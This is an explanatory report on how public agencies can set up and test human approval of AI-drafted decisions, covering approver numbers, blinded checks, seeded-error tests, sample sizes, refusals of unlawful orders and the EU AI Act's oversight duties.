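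A lighter workload doesn't necessarily make for a good job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The tutors had to comment on at least five of its conversations with students each week. They mostly found the load tolerable, but they disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. They reviewed conversations afterwards and did not have to approve each answer. Faas and colleagues argue that routinely approving every output provides no oversight.

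Adding a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on made the work more stimulating, and adding a sharing feature gave them a sense of working with colleagues. But the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Their comments went into only one update of the assistant, because the lecturer first wanted to establish how good the comments were. An approver who never learns what happened after refusing a draft would have the same doubt, even with a better screen.

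## Choosing an approval arrangement and testing it

An agency should first decide whether the approval step is meant to catch errors or to let someone refuse an unlawful action. To catch errors, an approver needs the file, enough time and some information about the case that doesn't come from the AI's draft. An approver who is there to refuse may already know that the action is unlawful, but needs the power to stop it and some protection from the people who want it done. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists access to information, power over the outcome and self-control among the conditions for effective oversight. Faas and colleagues add that understanding and control matter most when the overseer's job is to prevent unethical outcomes, and may matter less when the aim is only better performance.

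The number of approvers and the way their decisions are combined should depend on the purpose of the approval. Suppose each approver would refuse a particular unlawful order 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A sole approver would then stop the order 60 percent of the time. If three approvers must all agree, at least one will stop it 94 percent of the time. If any one of the three can approve it, and a manager can take it from one to the next, the order is stopped only when all three refuse, which happens 22 percent of the time. An agency that wants refusals to be effective should therefore make its software lock a refused file, so that nobody can quietly send it to a more willing colleague.

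### How many people, and what each one sees

A second approver is most useful when one person would miss many faults and the two tend to miss different ones. The best evidence is the simulation in which an independent second check raised nurses' catch rate by 11.4 percentage points. Suppose an agency produces 10,000 drafts a year, 200 of them faulty, and each check takes ten minutes. If a second approver helped as much as the second nurse did, the agency would catch about 23 more faults in 1,667 extra hours of work, or 73 hours per extra fault. If it could identify a fifth of the drafts that contained half the faults, and sent only those to a second approver, each extra fault caught would take about 29 hours.

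The evidence is weaker for rare faults. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes many experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, and notes that studies disagree about whether a second searcher helps. This matters more as AI improves, because an approver who sees fewer faulty drafts may miss a larger share of them.

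If the agency keeps two approvers, it should normally hide the first verdict from the second approver. Laboratory experiments support this blinded check fairly well, though it takes as much work as a full second review. The agency also has to enforce it through software, since the Sydney nurses independently checked only 1 percent of the doses that required it. Letting approvers talk to each other may make it easier for them to refuse, since Milgram's participants rarely continued after two colleagues had refused. The software can allow both independent checks and discussion by recording each approver's verdict before either sees the other's.

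The agency must also decide whether approvers judge the case before they see the AI's recommendation. Judging first gives them something to compare the recommendation with, but uses much of the time the AI saves. The evidence for judging first is indirect. The West Point cadets and the physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment all answered before seeing advice, so neither study shows how they would have done if they had seen the advice first. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a computer could gain by combining people's own judgments with the AI's estimates as well as possible. When people decided every case, at least 7.7 percent of their mistakes came from combining the evidence badly, which amounts to about two percentage points of accuracy.

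A faster option is to withhold the draft on a random tenth of files. If a full investigation takes 30 minutes and checking a draft takes ten, the average time per file rises only from ten minutes to 12. The approver stays in practice at reading files, and the agency learns how often someone working without the draft reaches a different result. But this does little to improve how the approver reviews the other files, so an agency with high stakes and few cases may prefer to have the approver judge every case before seeing the draft.

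### Feedback, prompts and workload

Giving approvers individual feedback is worth trying in either arrangement. In Cymek's control-room experiment, partners stopped slackening when they expected it. The hard part is finding out who was right, which requires seeded errors or expert reviews of real files. Airports seed errors with *threat image projection*, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes this as a source of feedback that screeners would otherwise lack, because they rarely see a real threat. It is less certain that feedback itself improves detection. In the last of their four experiments, Becker and colleagues found signs that seeded targets helped mainly by making people think targets were more common.

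Reminding approvers of their responsibility only when they disagree with the AI showed promise in one experiment, which had 24 physicians in each group. An approver who handles 40 files a day and disagrees with the AI on a tenth of them would see four reminders instead of 40, and might be less likely to ignore them. But the reminders work only if the approver judges each case before seeing the AI's answer, and they can't help when the approver and the AI make the same mistake.

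There is little direct evidence on how many files an approver should check a day. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a manageable caseload in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, but gives no number. An agency can set a first limit by timing officials who have no quota and using the times of those who find the faults. If they need 12 minutes a file, each can check 30 files in six hours, so 300 files a day would need ten approvers. Forcing everyone to wait before clicking "approve" is a poor substitute for a limit. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a compulsory delay did not stop people missing rare targets more often than common ones.

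### Running a test with seeded errors

An agency can test these choices on its own work by comparing how a chain of officials and a single official each approve human work and AI work. It needs files for which experts have already established the right answers. Staff outside the approval unit can then plant a fault in some of the files.

A lone official receives no draft, so the test case's difficulty has to be in the file. For example, a recipient's file might seem to justify termination until the reader reaches a medical certificate on page nine. In the other three arrangements, reviewers receive a draft, supposedly from a caseworker or the AI, that omits the certificate. The agency records whether a wrongful termination would have gone out. Because the caseworker's draft is already wrong, this tests the human chain's reviewers but not the caseworker's reading of the file.

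The agency also needs to know how often real drafts are wrong. Suppose 8 percent of caseworkers' drafts contain a fault and the reviewers miss 40 percent of those faults, while 3 percent of the AI's drafts contain a fault and a sole approver misses 60 percent. Then 3.2 percent of the letters sent by the human chain would be wrong, compared with 1.8 percent of those sent by the sole approver. Recipients would be better off with the sole approver, even though the approver misses a larger share of faults, because the AI makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers.

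The agency can randomly assign either files or people to the approval arrangements. Assigning files needs fewer officials, because the same official can decide some files alone and others with colleagues. But habits and feelings may carry over from one file to the next, so a test of felt responsibility should keep each person in one arrangement for several weeks.

The test should record felt responsibility, errors caught and refusals separately. Approvers can rate how responsible they feel from 0 to 100 right after deciding, before anyone tells them whether they were right. The agency should ask for this rating on error-free drafts too, so that the question doesn't reveal a planted error. An error counts as caught only if the approver identifies it, whether or not they reject the draft. The refusal record shows whether approvers stopped the action after identifying an error, and how many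 error-free drafts they stopped.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, already tests its staff in a similar way. Its quality division slips mock cases into the ordinary workload, aiming for about 5 percent of monthly output in the firearms section. The laboratory first studied how each section received evidence, so that the mock cases would look real (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Staff mark bullets with ultraviolet ink to track which gun fired them, and keep the mock evidence out of the national ballistics database. A benefits agency would likewise have to intercept a seeded termination letter before it reached a real recipient or the payment system.

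*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners completed 51 mock cases between December 2015 and June 2021. They never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they called 119 of 386 matching pairs and 106 of 143 non-matching pairs inconclusive. The laboratory accepted these answers because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. An agency testing its approvers has to decide in advance how to score requests for further inquiries, because if these requests never count against approvers, an approver can get a perfect score by making one every time.

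At least two Houston examiners also had to agree on each conclusion, so the results describe the laboratory's whole procedure rather than what one examiner would have done alone. An agency comparing a chain with a sole approver should record each person's verdict as well as the final one.

### How many seeded files the test needs

Suppose the agency wants to be able to tell a 60 percent catch rate from a 40 percent one. It accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80 percent chance of finding this one if it does. The standard formula for the number of seeded files in each arrangement is

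*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. With 0.6 and 0.4, this gives about 95 files.

The formula treats every file as a separate piece of evidence, but files checked by the same person are not fully separate, because careful people tend to do well on all of them. If each approver checks *m* seeded files and the correlation between one person's results is *ρ*, the agency has to multiply the number of files by

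1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten files per approver and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the agency needs about 179 files, or 18 approvers, in each arrangement. Detecting a smaller difference would require far more files.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Files per arrangement, ignoring correlation | Files per arrangement, allowing for it | Approvers per arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 40 | 75 | 8 |
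| 60% and 40% | 95 | 179 | 18 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 731 | 74 |

A chain gives one final result per file, so a test that needs 18 sole approvers needs 18 chains for comparison. With three people in each human chain and two in each machine-fed chain, testing all four arrangements would take 126 officials, which is more than many agencies have.

The agency would need considerably fewer people if each person worked in both arrangements, in random order, because differences in general carefulness would cancel out. About nine people could then compare the lone official with the sole approver by checking ten seeded files in each arrangement. The agency should recruit a few more, because the formula is less reliable with so few people and some may repeat in the second arrangement what they did in the first.

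Testing whether removing colleagues matters more for human drafts than for AI drafts is much harder. If removing them lowered the catch rate from 60 to 50 percent for human drafts and from 45 to 40 percent for AI drafts, the two effects would differ by five points. Detecting that difference would take more than 3,000 seeded files in each arrangement, even ignoring correlation. Most agencies should instead compare the two arrangements they are considering, often a chain of officials reviewing AI drafts and a sole approver.

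The agency should also decide beforehand how large a fall in the catch rate it would accept to use fewer staff. Suppose it tests 179 files in each arrangement and finds that the chain catches 55 percent of faults and the sole approver 50 percent. Allowing for correlation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of using the sole approver runs from a 19-point loss to a 9-point gain. The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not mean the agency can safely remove the other officials.

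### How the test can mislead

Approvers may check more carefully because they know someone is watching. Neuman and colleagues note that most forensic proficiency tests are open, meaning examiners know they are being tested, and that this may inflate their accuracy. Seeded files should therefore look and arrive like ordinary ones. The agency can tell staff that it uses seeded files without identifying them.

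Even well-hidden seeds can change how people work. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only one in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without more false alarms. Concentrating the extra displays in the middle of the session worked about as well.

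This helps an agency that keeps using seeds, but it is a problem for one that stops when the test ends. If 2 percent of real drafts are faulty and the agency makes 5 percent of the workload seeded faults, approvers see faults in about 7 percent of files. They may then catch a larger share of faults during the test than they will once faults become rare again. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the extra trials mostly helped with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Similarly, an agency that seeds only missing medical certificates may make approvers better at finding those but not other faults.

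Seeds can also be too easy. Suppose approvers catch 90 percent of obvious faults and 10 percent of obscure ones. If 80 percent of the seeds are obvious, approvers will catch 74 percent of the seeds. If only 20 percent of real faults are obvious, they will catch 26 percent of real faults. The agency should report results for each kind of fault and weight each result by how often that kind turns up when experts re-investigate real files.

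Review times can't replace seeded errors, because people can look for a long time without paying attention, as the circuit-board inspectors apparently did. Very short times are still a warning that nobody could have read the file.

A staff survey cannot replace tests of how many faults each arrangement catches. Sole approvers might rate their responsibility at 85 out of 100 and catch 40 percent of the faults, while members of a chain rate theirs at 65 and together catch 60 percent. The survey would correctly show that sole approvers feel more responsible, but an agency that relied on it would choose the arrangement that lets more faults through.

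### Why refusal is harder to test

An agency can test an approver by leaving out a payslip, because it knows the approver should notice. Testing with an unlawful order is much harder. Lawyers may disagree about whether a realistic order is unlawful, and one that everybody recognises as unlawful tests only the easiest cases. Refusing a real order may also mean disobeying a superior or risking a job, whereas an approver who suspects a test can refuse without consequence. To make the risk feel real, the agency would have to deceive its staff and put them under serious pressure, which may be unethical. It could seldom repeat the exercise, because staff would talk about it afterwards.

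An agency's own managers may also be the wrong people to run the test. A manager who wants unlawful orders carried out has little reason to find out who would refuse them, except perhaps to replace those people. An inspector or court outside the agency would be better able to run the test and keep individual results confidential.

The agency can still run a limited test by giving approvers fictional cases with a clear legal prohibition and a message from a manager urging approval. It should ask what they noticed as well as what they decided. Suppose two groups of 100 approvers each produce 40 refusals, all from people who recognised that the order was unlawful. If 50 people in the first group recognised this, 80 percent of them refused. If 80 people in the second group did, only 50 percent of them refused. The first group mainly needs help recognising unlawful orders, while the second needs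 protection when refusing them.

Small samples are a particular problem here because one failure can do great harm. If 20 approvers each face one staged order and all refuse, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This assumes approvers would behave the same way under real pressure. An agency worried about unlawful orders should therefore rely less on test results and more on safeguards such as job protection, a lock on refused files and a route to an outside authority.

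### What the EU AI Act requires

European agencies will also have legal duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

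None of this generally requires more than one approver, except for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. There, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

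*Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the rule. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic records of their separate checks can be enough. The rule doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion, so an agency might comply without a blinded check.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include benefit decisions and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2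 August 2030 in any case.

An agency can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI systems by adding a human approver. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

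Until that guidance and the technical standards exist, it will be hard to say what counts as effective oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking. An auditor with a checklist could ask whether the approver had training on automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This takes little effort, but an approver can complete the training and still sign faulty drafts. The auditor could instead test whether the approver detects bad outputs and overrides them correctly. That takes time and expertise, and results from one workplace may not hold in another.

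Langer and colleagues also warn that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Definitions of fairness conflict, for example, so two experts may disagree about whether an approver should have stopped a decision. Without concrete standards, an agency could justify almost any arrangement after the fact. This is harder to do if the agency writes down, before the test, the purpose of the approval step, the faults it should catch and the lowest acceptable catch rate.

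They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but an arrangement can pass every item on a checklist and still miss most faults. An agency that stops people's benefits should therefore run a seeded test even when the checklist finds no problems, and repeat it after major changes to the AI, the rules or the staff.
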